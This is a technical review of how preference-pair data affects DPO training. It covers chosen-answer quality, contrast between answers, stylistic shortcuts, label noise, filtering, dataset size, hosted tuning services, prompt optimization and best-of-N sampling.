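Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen answers matter most. Suppose that for each prompt the chosen answer comes from a distribution πw and the rejected answer comes independently from a distribution πl. They prove that the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then proportional to

πref(y | x) × [πw(y | x) / πl(y | x)]^(1/β)

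An answer's probability therefore depends on how much more common it is among chosen answers than among rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected answers came from the reference model, πl and πref cancel, and the best policy is πw. In that case, DPO trains the policy to imitate the source of the chosen answers, so the policy won't learn to write better answers than that source does.

They get a similar result when the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. If training pushes down each answer as often as the policy writes it, the pushes cancel out on average. For small β, this leaves roughly the SFT gradient on the chosen answers plus a weak pull towards the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen answers.

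There is a proof that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer isn't in any preference pair, although likelihood displacement shows that the result doesn't hold exactly in real networks.

In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT only. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank each set of five from best to worst.

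| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7. The mathematics and instruction scores moved by less than two points either way, so the effect was mostly on general chat.

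Replacing a weak chosen answer with the best one also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so this table can't separate the two effects. The researchers therefore built more datasets that varied either the quality of the chosen answers or the gap, while holding the other steady. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

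### Pairs of weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu model and came to nearly the opposite view. They hypothesized that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) even if both are worse than what it would write itself.

A toy experiment shows that DPO learns from the difference between the answers in a pair. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headers per answer. After SFT on answers with three headers, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs where an answer with three headers was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1. DPO on the reversed pairs cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headers on both sides left it at 6.1. When three headers were preferred to two, the model learned to use more headers, even though every example had fewer than it normally wrote. It did not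 learn a limit, and made nearly every word a header.

The larger experiment replaced Tülu 3's preference data, which GPT-4o had judged and which included answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. No judge rated the pairs. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

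| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs worked as well as the original data. This was also true for a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the small-model pairs and 54.8 with its own preference data.

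The "weak" models here are weak on average, but not at every skill. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems where Tülu scored 31.2, so Tülu's improvement on those problems could have come from chosen answers that were better than its own. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen is a better test because it solved only 66.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with Tülu's 76.0%. Training on its answers still raised Tülu to 79.8%.

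### How contrast can teach what imitation can't

Suppose one writer solves 60% of problems, a weaker one solves 40%, and both ramble in 90% of their answers. The student model already solves 80% and seldom rambles. SFT on the stronger writer's answers would pull the student down to 60% and teach it to ramble. If the stronger writer's answers are instead paired as chosen against the weaker writer's as rejected, correct solutions are more common among the chosen answers, while rambling is equally common in both. DPO on these pairs therefore pushes the student towards correct solutions without pushing it towards rambling.

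The formula from Pan and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. In this example, β is 1 and the student is also the reference model.

| Answer | Rejected writer | Chosen writer | Student before | After SFT on chosen | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Fair | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Bad | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Both writers rarely give good answers, but good answers are 1.5 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, the highest ratio of the three. The student writes good answers more often than either writer does. At β = 0.1, 92% of its answers would be good. So the argument that a DPO-trained model can't do better than the chosen answers depends on the special case where the reference model wrote the rejected answers and β is 1.

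Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. They represent each model as a vector, and a model is more accurate the more closely its vector points in the true direction. Subtracting the weaker teacher's vector from the stronger one's gives a vector that points partly in the true direction, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, those errors are usually mostly unrelated to the student's own, so they do limited damage if training stops in time.

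They then tested how large the difference has to be, using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Chosen answers from a model much weaker than Tülu gave smaller gains, but once the model producing them was about as good as Tülu, switching to a better model added little.

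Two of the pairings left Tülu worse than it was before DPO. Both used chosen answers from a 72B model, with rejected answers from a 32B model in one and a 14B model in the other. These rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own, and the probabilities Tülu gave to chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was training Tülu to avoid good answers.

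### How Olmo 3 used contrast

The developers of Olmo 3 built much of its preference data on this idea. For the Think models, they took 200,000 prompts on subjects including chat, mathematics, programming, science and safety. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The developers filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since a mistake in a rejected answer may make the contrast more useful.

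They had first tried imitation. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks for a development version with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 after its usual SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs instead | 72.9 |

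SFT on the chosen answers lowered all ten scores. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that these answers were weaker than the ones Olmo 3 had already learned from in SFT. This is good evidence that DPO can improve a model using answers that are no longer worth imitating. The experiment doesn't test whether weak chosen answers are enough, because the model that wrote them scored 13 points higher than Olmo 3. DPO didn't raise every score, though. The score for precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2 with DPO and to 76.0 with SFT.

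The Instruct version of Olmo 3 answers without a long chain of reasoning, so experiments on it needed less compute. The developers compared several sources of preference pairs, again with a 7-billion-parameter model, using the average score on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from OLMo 2, the previous generation | 55.5 |
| The same method with a newer judge and better writers | 55.4 |
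| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Upgrading the judge and the writers did not improve results by itself. Ettinger and colleagues think the writers had all become so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Making the rejected answers worse did improve results.

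Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best average score, 2.8 points above the Qwen3 pairs alone. About 70% of that gain came from one benchmark, a set of reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Scores for chat and for following precise instructions rose by about four points each, and the other six benchmarks changed by less than one point. The mixture is clearly better, but the average makes the improvement look more general than it was.

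### When two writers are too few

Pairs from two fixed models have a weakness that more data can't cure. The two models differ in habits as well as in ability, and every pair repeats the same differences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much this gives away. If a fraction p₁ of the chosen answers and p₂ of the rejected ones have some feature, and the two models write independently, then guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

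½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

In the earlier example, one writer solves 60% of problems and the other solves 40%, so correctness alone gives the right label 60% of the time. If the stronger writer also uses headings in 90% of its answers and the weaker one in 10%, headings alone give the right label 90% of the time. The policy can then lower its loss far more easily by learning to use headings than by learning to solve problems. With many writers, a model that often uses headings sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so headings predict the label less reliably.

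To test this, Curci and colleagues took the judged preference data made for OLMo 2 1B, kept the prompts, and replaced all the answers with answers from two models. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on five versions with replaced answers lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also did better with the judged data, gaining 2.2 points on average, compared with a loss of 0.4 points when Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the answers.

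In the two-model pairs, shortcuts such as length or formatting often distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one. Qwen3 32B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 81% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of the judged pairs. For two OLMo 2 models, length didn't distinguish the answers, but formatting did. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only features such as bold text and numbered lists scored the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time, and 100% of the time for another pair of models. During training, policies learned to rank two-model pairs correctly much more often than judged pairs, even though training on two-model pairs improved benchmark results less.

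This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody removed the shortcuts to see whether the scores recovered. As an indirect test, Curci and colleagues had nine models write the answers and paired models from different ability tiers, still with no judge. For three of the four students, this improved on the average two-model dataset and closed 16% to 39% of the gap to the judged data. It did nothing for the fourth, Mistral-7B. Style can therefore explain some of the shortfall, but judging each pair individually probably matters too.

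### Do these findings conflict?

The two 2025 studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that widening the gap stops helping much after a certain point. Pan and colleagues may have seen such small effects because even their narrow gaps were already past that point. They measured gaps with a reward model, while Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings, so the gap sizes aren't comparable.

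The studies also emphasize different tests. Pan and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly from AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks. In the delta experiments, AlpacaEval 2 scores depended heavily on which model wrote the chosen answers. Tülu scored 15.8 when the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen wrote them and 36.1 when the 3-billion-parameter one did. A pleasing style raises scores on a chat benchmark, and a policy can learn that style directly from good chosen answers. For mathematics, the chosen answer may only need to be better reasoned than the rejected one.

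The 2026 study's results are harder to reconcile with Olmo 3's. Both projects used pairs in which the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. These pairs raised the average score by 5.7 points in the Olmo 3 experiments, but changed it by only −0.1 to +0.7 points for the five models Curci and colleagues trained. The projects used different prompts, benchmarks and starting models, any of which might explain the gap. Olmo 3's starting model was also newer and had been through much more SFT. Both projects found that judged pairs of responses from several models add something that two-model pairs lack.

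One experiment could settle most of this by training a single student on a fixed set of prompts and varying three things independently: whether the chosen answers are worse than, equal to or better than the student's own, how wide the gap is between chosen and rejected answers, and whether two or many models write the answers. Each combination would need its own learning rate, and separate scores for chat and for tasks that a program can check. To test the role of style, another model could rewrite both answers in every pair to the same length and format. If two-model pairs then worked as well as judged ones, the shortcuts had caused their worse results. Rewriting might also change the content, so school mathematics would be a sensible place to start, because a program can check that the final answers haven't changed.

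Current evidence suggests that DPO does not need excellent chosen answers. Chosen answers about as good as those of the model being trained can be enough, at least outside general chat, if the rejected answers are worse in ways that matter.

### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose one answer's score is 2 higher than another's, so judges with perfect attention would prefer it 88% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the observed rate falls to 73%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1. With enough data, DPO would still learn which answer is better, but only about half the margin. It would learn to prefer the worse answer only if more than half the labels were flipped. More data doesn't correct a consistent bias in the judge.

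Geng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that DPO tolerates a fair amount of labelling error. They labelled the larger model's answer as the preferred one in every pair, which matched GPT-4o's choice in 80.5% of pairs. The average score was 63.4 with these labels and 62.9 when GPT-4o relabelled the pairs. Changing about a fifth of the labels therefore made little difference, but GPT-4o also makes mistakes, and nobody knows which set of labels was more accurate.

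Reversing every label does harm the model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9 before DPO. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama raised its score to 64.3, while training it on the reversed labels lowered its score to 63.2. A more direct test would flip a known share of the labels, such as 10%, 20% and 40%, and retrain each time.

### Filtering

A developer who doubts the labels can keep only the clearest cases. Yao and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B's own answers and kept only 3.45% of them. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 points. An answer counted as good if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad if none was above 4, provided the scores didn't vary too much.

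The study mainly used KTO. Mistral-7B scored 7.41 on MT-Bench without this training. After KTO training on the same number of examples, it scored 7.50 with the filtered answers, 7.18 with answers that the helpfulness judge alone had picked, and 7.10 with a random selection, so the last two selections made the model worse.

For DPO, the researchers needed a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, which left 742 pairs. The resulting model scored 7.35, compared with 7.08 after DPO on 10,000 ordinary pairs, but this was still slightly below the model's score before DPO. Filtering may explain only part of the difference between the two DPO runs, because the 742 pairs were also on-policy and a shorter run gives DPO less opportunity to make the model worse.

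Other details also call for caution:

- Without the flaw penalty, only 172 more answers passed the filter, but KTO's score fell from 7.50 to 7.24. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few examples.
- On Llama 3.1 8B, the filtered data gave 7.80, slightly below the 7.85 the model had scored before training.
- Mistral-7B's score on mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. The conciseness judge may have rejected long derivations, so the filter may have built in its own bias.
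- Filtering harder doesn't keep helping. Results got worse when the filter passed only about 1% of answers.

The choice of judge had little effect on MT-Bench scores. Switching between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini changed more than a quarter of the selected answers, but the scores were 7.45 and 7.46.

A filter can also remove pairs that teach the model shortcuts, such as favoring longer answers. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The model's answers became much shorter, and its mathematics scores fell at first, but it did better after reinforcement learning.

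### How many pairs are enough?

A few dozen pairs seem to achieve very little. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using pairs in which Shakespeare's continuation was chosen and the model's was rejected. They measured how closely new continuations matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

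| Pairs | Prompts | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 0 |

Repeating the evaluation of the SFT model with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.28, so even the largest gain could be due to chance. Adding four more rejected continuations for each prompt didn't help, which suggests that new prompts are more useful than extra continuations for existing prompts.

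A large number of pairs doesn't guarantee a gain either. In the same study, GPT-2 learned from 283,011 examples to tell whether two questions meant the same thing. DPO treated the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. Accuracy rose from 89.87% after SFT to 90.05% after DPO, with one run of each method. The pairs contained no information that SFT hadn't already used. Feng and Yang studied only one very small model, and their published loss formula omits the reference model, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary DPO on larger models.

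A few thousand pairs can be enough to change how a model chats. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, pairs for 4,603 OpenAssistant prompts raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 20.9, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 to 72.3.

Adding more preference pairs can eventually lower some scores. For Olmo 3, chat and logic puzzle scores stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stayed flat or fell with further training. Competition mathematics scores were still rising when the others began to fall. The developers trained once through each dataset, so larger datasets also meant longer training, and over-optimization could explain the decline. They tuned dataset size along with the learning rate.

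The subjects of the prompts also matter, but adding prompts on a subject doesn't always make the model better at it. When the Olmo 3 developers added more programming prompts, scores on programming tests fell. A programming prompt improves the model's programming only if the chosen answer is a better program than the rejected one, not just longer or tidier. The developers tested nine hand-made mixtures of prompts, which generally did better than sampling prompts almost evenly.

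### What to check before training

Most of these problems show up in a sample of the data or in a short trial run.

1. **Read some pairs without looking at the labels.** Mark the better answer in about 200 of them, then compare. If you agree with the labels 80% of the time, the margin of error is about five or six points. Look for a pattern in the disagreements, since a consistent bias does more harm than scattered mistakes.
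2. **Compare the chosen answers with the model's own.** Have the model answer a few hundred of the prompts and judge the results against the chosen answers. If the chosen answers usually lose, avoid SFT on them, and be careful with a likelihood term in the loss.
3. **Look at the contrast.** Drop pairs where you can't say what makes one answer better. Be especially suspicious when the rejected answer is also far better than anything the model can write.
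4. **Try to guess the labels from style.** Fit a simple classifier to length, headings, lists and bold text. If it does much better than chance, limit the difference in length, add more writers or rewrite the answers to a common format. Do this separately for each subject, because a habit that favors the chosen answer in mathematics and the rejected one in programming can cancel out in the total.
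5. **Compare the prompts with real requests.** Count distinct prompts as well as pairs, and look for kinds of request that are missing. Remove any prompts that also appear in the tests.
6. **Run a small trial.** Train on a quarter of the pairs, half of them and all of them, and judge newly written answers each time. Also run SFT on the chosen answers alone. If that does just as well, the rejected answers are adding nothing, and DPO isn't worth the extra computation.

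## Why DPO cannot be run through an inference-only API, and what can be done instead

Even excellent preference pairs are no use for DPO unless someone can change the model's weights. Every DPO training step needs three things:

1. The log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to two fixed answers.
2. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the policy's weights.
3. A way to save the changed weights and run the changed model, first for the next training step and later for users.

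An inference-only API doesn't give the customer the second or third item, so the customer can't run DPO on the model behind it. But the provider has everything on the list, so it can sell DPO as a service, called hosted tuning.

| Kind of access | Log-probabilities of given answers | Gradients | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| API that returns text | No | No | No |
| API that also returns some token probabilities | Partly | No | No |
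| Hosted tuning | The provider computes them | The provider computes them | The provider keeps and serves them |
| Training service for open-weight models | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes |
| Own copy of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Scoring a given answer through an API

If the API returned only text, a customer could only estimate an answer's probability by sampling many times and counting how often that answer appears. An answer with a log-probability of −40, like the chosen one in the worked pair, would appear about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ samples.

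Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the tokens the model has written, along with a few likely alternatives at each position. But DPO needs the probabilities of the tokens in the dataset, which the model may never have written. A customer could look these up one at a time, for example by sending the prompt with the first ten tokens of an answer and finding the eleventh in the list of alternatives. For 10,000 pairs of 200-token answers, that would take 4 million requests. If a token is missing from the list, the customer learns only that its probability is lower than those listed.

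This method also requires an API that can continue a partly written answer, and some providers have removed that option. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released on July 21, 2026, return an error if a request ends with text attributed to the model.

Exact log-probabilities wouldn't be enough either, because the loss starts at 0.69 for every pair and can't fall until the weights change.

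### Gradients and changed weights

Computing a gradient normally requires the activations inside the network, which an inference-only API doesn't return.

Some training methods don't compute gradients this way. They shift all the weights slightly in a random direction, measure the loss, then shift them the opposite way and measure it again. The difference gives a rough estimate of the slope in that direction. These methods relax the second requirement, but they still have to write new values into the weights, so the third requirement matters most.

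A customer can still change the prompt, and an instruction such as "answer in two sentences" changes the probabilities of the model's answers. In principle, the customer could treat the model with the instruction as the policy and the model without it as the reference, then search for the instruction with the lowest DPO loss. This would be an unusual form of prompt optimization, and it would still need log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers in each preference pair.

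### DPO as a hosted service

In hosted tuning, the customer uploads preference pairs, the provider trains its own model on them, and the customer uses the tuned model through the API. Support for this varies between providers and changes quickly.

| Provider | Models | Status | Date of the latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Closed to new users; last jobs on January 6, 2027 | November 24, 2026 |
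| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite at launch; newer models uncertain | Offered | November 24, 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | Offered | February 13, 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova | Offered | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | No tuning through the Claude API | October 3, 2026 |

To run DPO through OpenAI, the customer uploads a JSONL file in which each line holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred answer. Each example must be text only and cover a single turn of conversation. The customer can set β from 0 to 2 or let the platform choose it. OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers first.

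After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 safety categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model's deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

OpenAI is now closing its self-serve tuning platform, including DPO. The dates come from its guide and from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
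|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never run a tuning job could no longer start one |
| July 2, 2026 | The same applied to organizations that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions |

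A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore be able to use the tuned model for about a week. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as a replacement, but customers won't be able to tune that model through the self-serve platform after January 6 either.

Google calls its service preference tuning. An undated forum announcement, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, says the service uses DPO and supports Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

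It is less clear whether the service covers newer models. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* used Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by July. This suggests that the newer model is supported but doesn't guarantee it. Google's release notes announce reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.5 Flash on June 15, 2026, general availability of supervised tuning for three Gemini 3 models on October 19, and supervised tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, but have no matching announcement for preference tuning. A customer should check the current list of supported models before paying for labels.

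Google Cloud still offered preference tuning on November 24, 2026, listing it alongside supervised and reinforcement learning tuning. It gave hundreds to thousands of pairs as the typical dataset size.

As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists a limit of 10 million text examples of up to 131,072 tokens each. Customers can choose the number of epochs, the learning rate multiplier, β, and an adapter size of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Google recommends a β between 0.01 and 0.5 and warns that the model learns nothing at 0. This is because β multiplies the whole DPO gradient.

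Google bills each example for twice the prompt's tokens plus the tokens of the two answers, because DPO processes the prompt once with each answer. With a 300-token prompt and two 300-token answers, a pair counts as 1,200 tokens, so one pass over 5,000 pairs is billed as 6 million tokens. As of November 30, 2026, Google Cloud charged the same to run a tuned model as to run the base model on its global endpoint. In specific regions, a tuned model cost 1.5 times as much.

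Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models through its own cloud. On July 7, 2025, *June Fine-Tuning Updates*, a post by an employee using the name AliciaFrame (2025), announced DPO for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. On February 13, 2026, Microsoft (2026) published instructions for running a DPO job, with the same three fields for each pair as OpenAI's format.

Microsoft's dates can differ from OpenAI's. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, posted on February 26, 2026, another employee, davevoutila (2026), said existing customers could keep tuning both models and confirmed that Microsoft keeps running tuned models for a time after it retires their base models. Someone with a tuned OpenAI model should therefore check Microsoft's schedule separately.

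AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (July 2025) introduced DPO for Nova, Amazon's own family of models, with either LoRA or full training. Customers can run LoRA-trained models on demand and pay per request, but fully trained models need reserved capacity. AWS still listed DPO for Nova in August 2026.

Amazon also has a simpler serverless option, in which it chooses and manages the hardware. Customers can change settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and Amazon presets the rest. Customers who run their own training jobs on Amazon's machines can change the full list of settings.

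As of October 3, 2026, Anthropic's *Glossary* states that the Claude API "does not currently offer fine-tuning" and refers interested customers to their Anthropic contact. Some customers may be able to arrange fine-tuning privately, but an ordinary API customer can't run DPO on Claude.

Hosted DPO also tends to lag behind the newest models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, and its release notes up to November 23 announce no tuning for the Gemini 4 family. OpenAI's DPO service is ending with the GPT-4.1 family, while its current models are from the GPT-6 generation. A developer who wants the most capable closed model can therefore usually only run inference on it.

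### What the customer doesn't control

Customers of hosted tuning services control the data and a few settings, and the provider decides the rest, including the loss. Google, for example, offers no setting for a likelihood term or length normalization, so a customer whose tuned model becomes too wordy has to change the preference pairs instead, perhaps by limiting the difference in length between the two answers.

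Monitoring is limited too. Google automatically records the preference loss on the training pairs and on any validation pairs the customer supplies. That loss is a poor guide to over-optimization, but Google also saves intermediate versions of the model by default, so a customer can generate answers from several and judge which is best.

Google's tuning service may not support repeated rounds of DPO. Google recommends supervised tuning followed by preference tuning. Its overview of continuous tuning lists further supervised rounds, reinforcement learning after supervised tuning, and further reinforcement learning, but not repeated preference tuning. Customers can still make their first set of preference pairs on-policy by sampling both answers through the API from the model they plan to tune.

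The customer doesn't receive the weights of a closed model, so a tuned version lasts only as long as the provider runs it. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave six months' notice for GPT-4.1 nano, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on October 14, 2026.

The replacement model may not be tunable before the old one shuts down. In April 2026, a customer running a production service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's forum what to move to (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Google had scheduled the shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Pro for June 17 and didn't yet offer supervised tuning for any Gemini 3 model. A limited preview of tuning for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite arrived on May 20, and tuning for Gemini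 3.5 Flash followed on June 22, five days after the planned shutdown.

The time for starting new tuning jobs is even shorter, because Google Cloud blocks them one month before a model retires. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the two models in the original DPO announcement, may already be retired. A customer reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that Google Cloud listed its retirement date as October 20, 2026, while Google's other API listed no shutdown date.

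When any of these models is retired, a customer who has kept the prompts, answers, labels and labelling instructions can use them to train a successor, though the old answers will be off-policy, meaning the new model didn't generate them. A separate set of test prompts helps to check whether the new base model needs tuning at all.

### Turning pairs into instructions

When a developer has no access to the weights, the cheapest way to use preference pairs is to improve the prompt. The developer can read a few hundred pairs, or have a language model read them, and write down what distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If labellers consistently preferred emails with a specific new deadline, the developer can add an instruction to include one. The developer can also put a few pairs in the prompt as examples, with the reasons for each choice.

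The developer should then test the instruction on prompts that weren't used to write it, by comparing new answers with and without the instruction. Google Cloud advises customers to find the best prompt before they consider tuning, so this work is useful even if the developer uses DPO later.

A prompt can state only preferences that someone has put into words, and it adds to the cost of every request. From January 1, 2027, Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost $1.50 per million input tokens, so a 500-token instruction will add $0.75 per 1,000 requests, or less if the provider caches it.

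### Letting a program improve the prompt

*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng et al., 2023) used preference pairs to train a small model that rewrites users' prompts. The method, BPO, has four steps.

1. Collect about 14,000 preference pairs from public datasets.
2. Show a language model each prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and have it rewrite the prompt so that an answer like the chosen one becomes more likely.
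3. Train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to turn the original prompts into the rewritten ones.
4. In use, pass each user's prompt through this model before sending it to the API.

For the student who asked how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment, the rewritten prompt might add that the reply should be polite, acknowledge the delay and propose a new date. The large model's weights stay the same, but the prompt it receives now includes the qualities people tend to prefer.

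Judges preferred ChatGPT's answers to prompts rewritten by BPO over its answers to the original prompts by a margin of 22 percentage points. For GPT-4, the margin was 10 points. The smaller gain for GPT-4 suggests that stronger models need less help working out what a user wants, so models from 2026 may gain even less. BPO can also misread a request, and the large model would then answer the wrong question.

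Later methods search for better text without training a rewriter. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves one instruction for a whole task. It runs the current instruction on some examples, then gives a language model the results and written feedback to produce a revised instruction. It keeps several candidates that each do best on some of the examples, so that one early favourite doesn't dominate the search. In the paper's experiments, GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method by up to 20% with up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks.

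GEPA needs a score for each attempt, which preference pairs don't provide directly. A developer can train a reward model on the pairs, or use them to write instructions for a judge and check that the judge agrees with the labels. The search can exploit flaws in the reward model or the judge, so people should read some of the final answers.

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) instead improves each answer separately. The language model writes several answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The language model then explains why one is better and uses the explanation to write new answers. After a few rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through SFT but not preference training did better than Meta's Instruct version, which had been through both. The weights don't change, but every request takes several rounds of generation.

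### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use preference pairs to train a reward model on their own hardware, then use that model to pick the best of N answers from the API. The reward model can be much smaller than the model that writes the answers, as Swamy and colleagues found with summaries.

Best-of-N sampling moves the distribution of answers away from the API model's usual one, and a short derivation gives the distance. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the probability that a single sample scores lower than a given answer. If there are no ties, selection makes an answer N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this factor over the selected answers:

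KL = log N + (N − 1) × average of log u

For the best of N samples, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. This is an upper bound for language models because they choose among separate texts, as Beirami and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). For example, if a model had only two equally likely answers, the best of 16 would almost always be the better one, and the KL divergence would be 0.69.

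The table also gives the probability that the selected answer scores higher than one fresh sample, N/(N + 1), and the cost of 1,000 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The costs are for 500-token prompts and 500-token answers at the standard prices Google Cloud will charge from January 2027, $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. They exclude the cost of running the reward model.

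| N | KL divergence, at most | Scores higher than one fresh sample | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | $4.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | $9 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | $18 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | $72 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99% | $576 |

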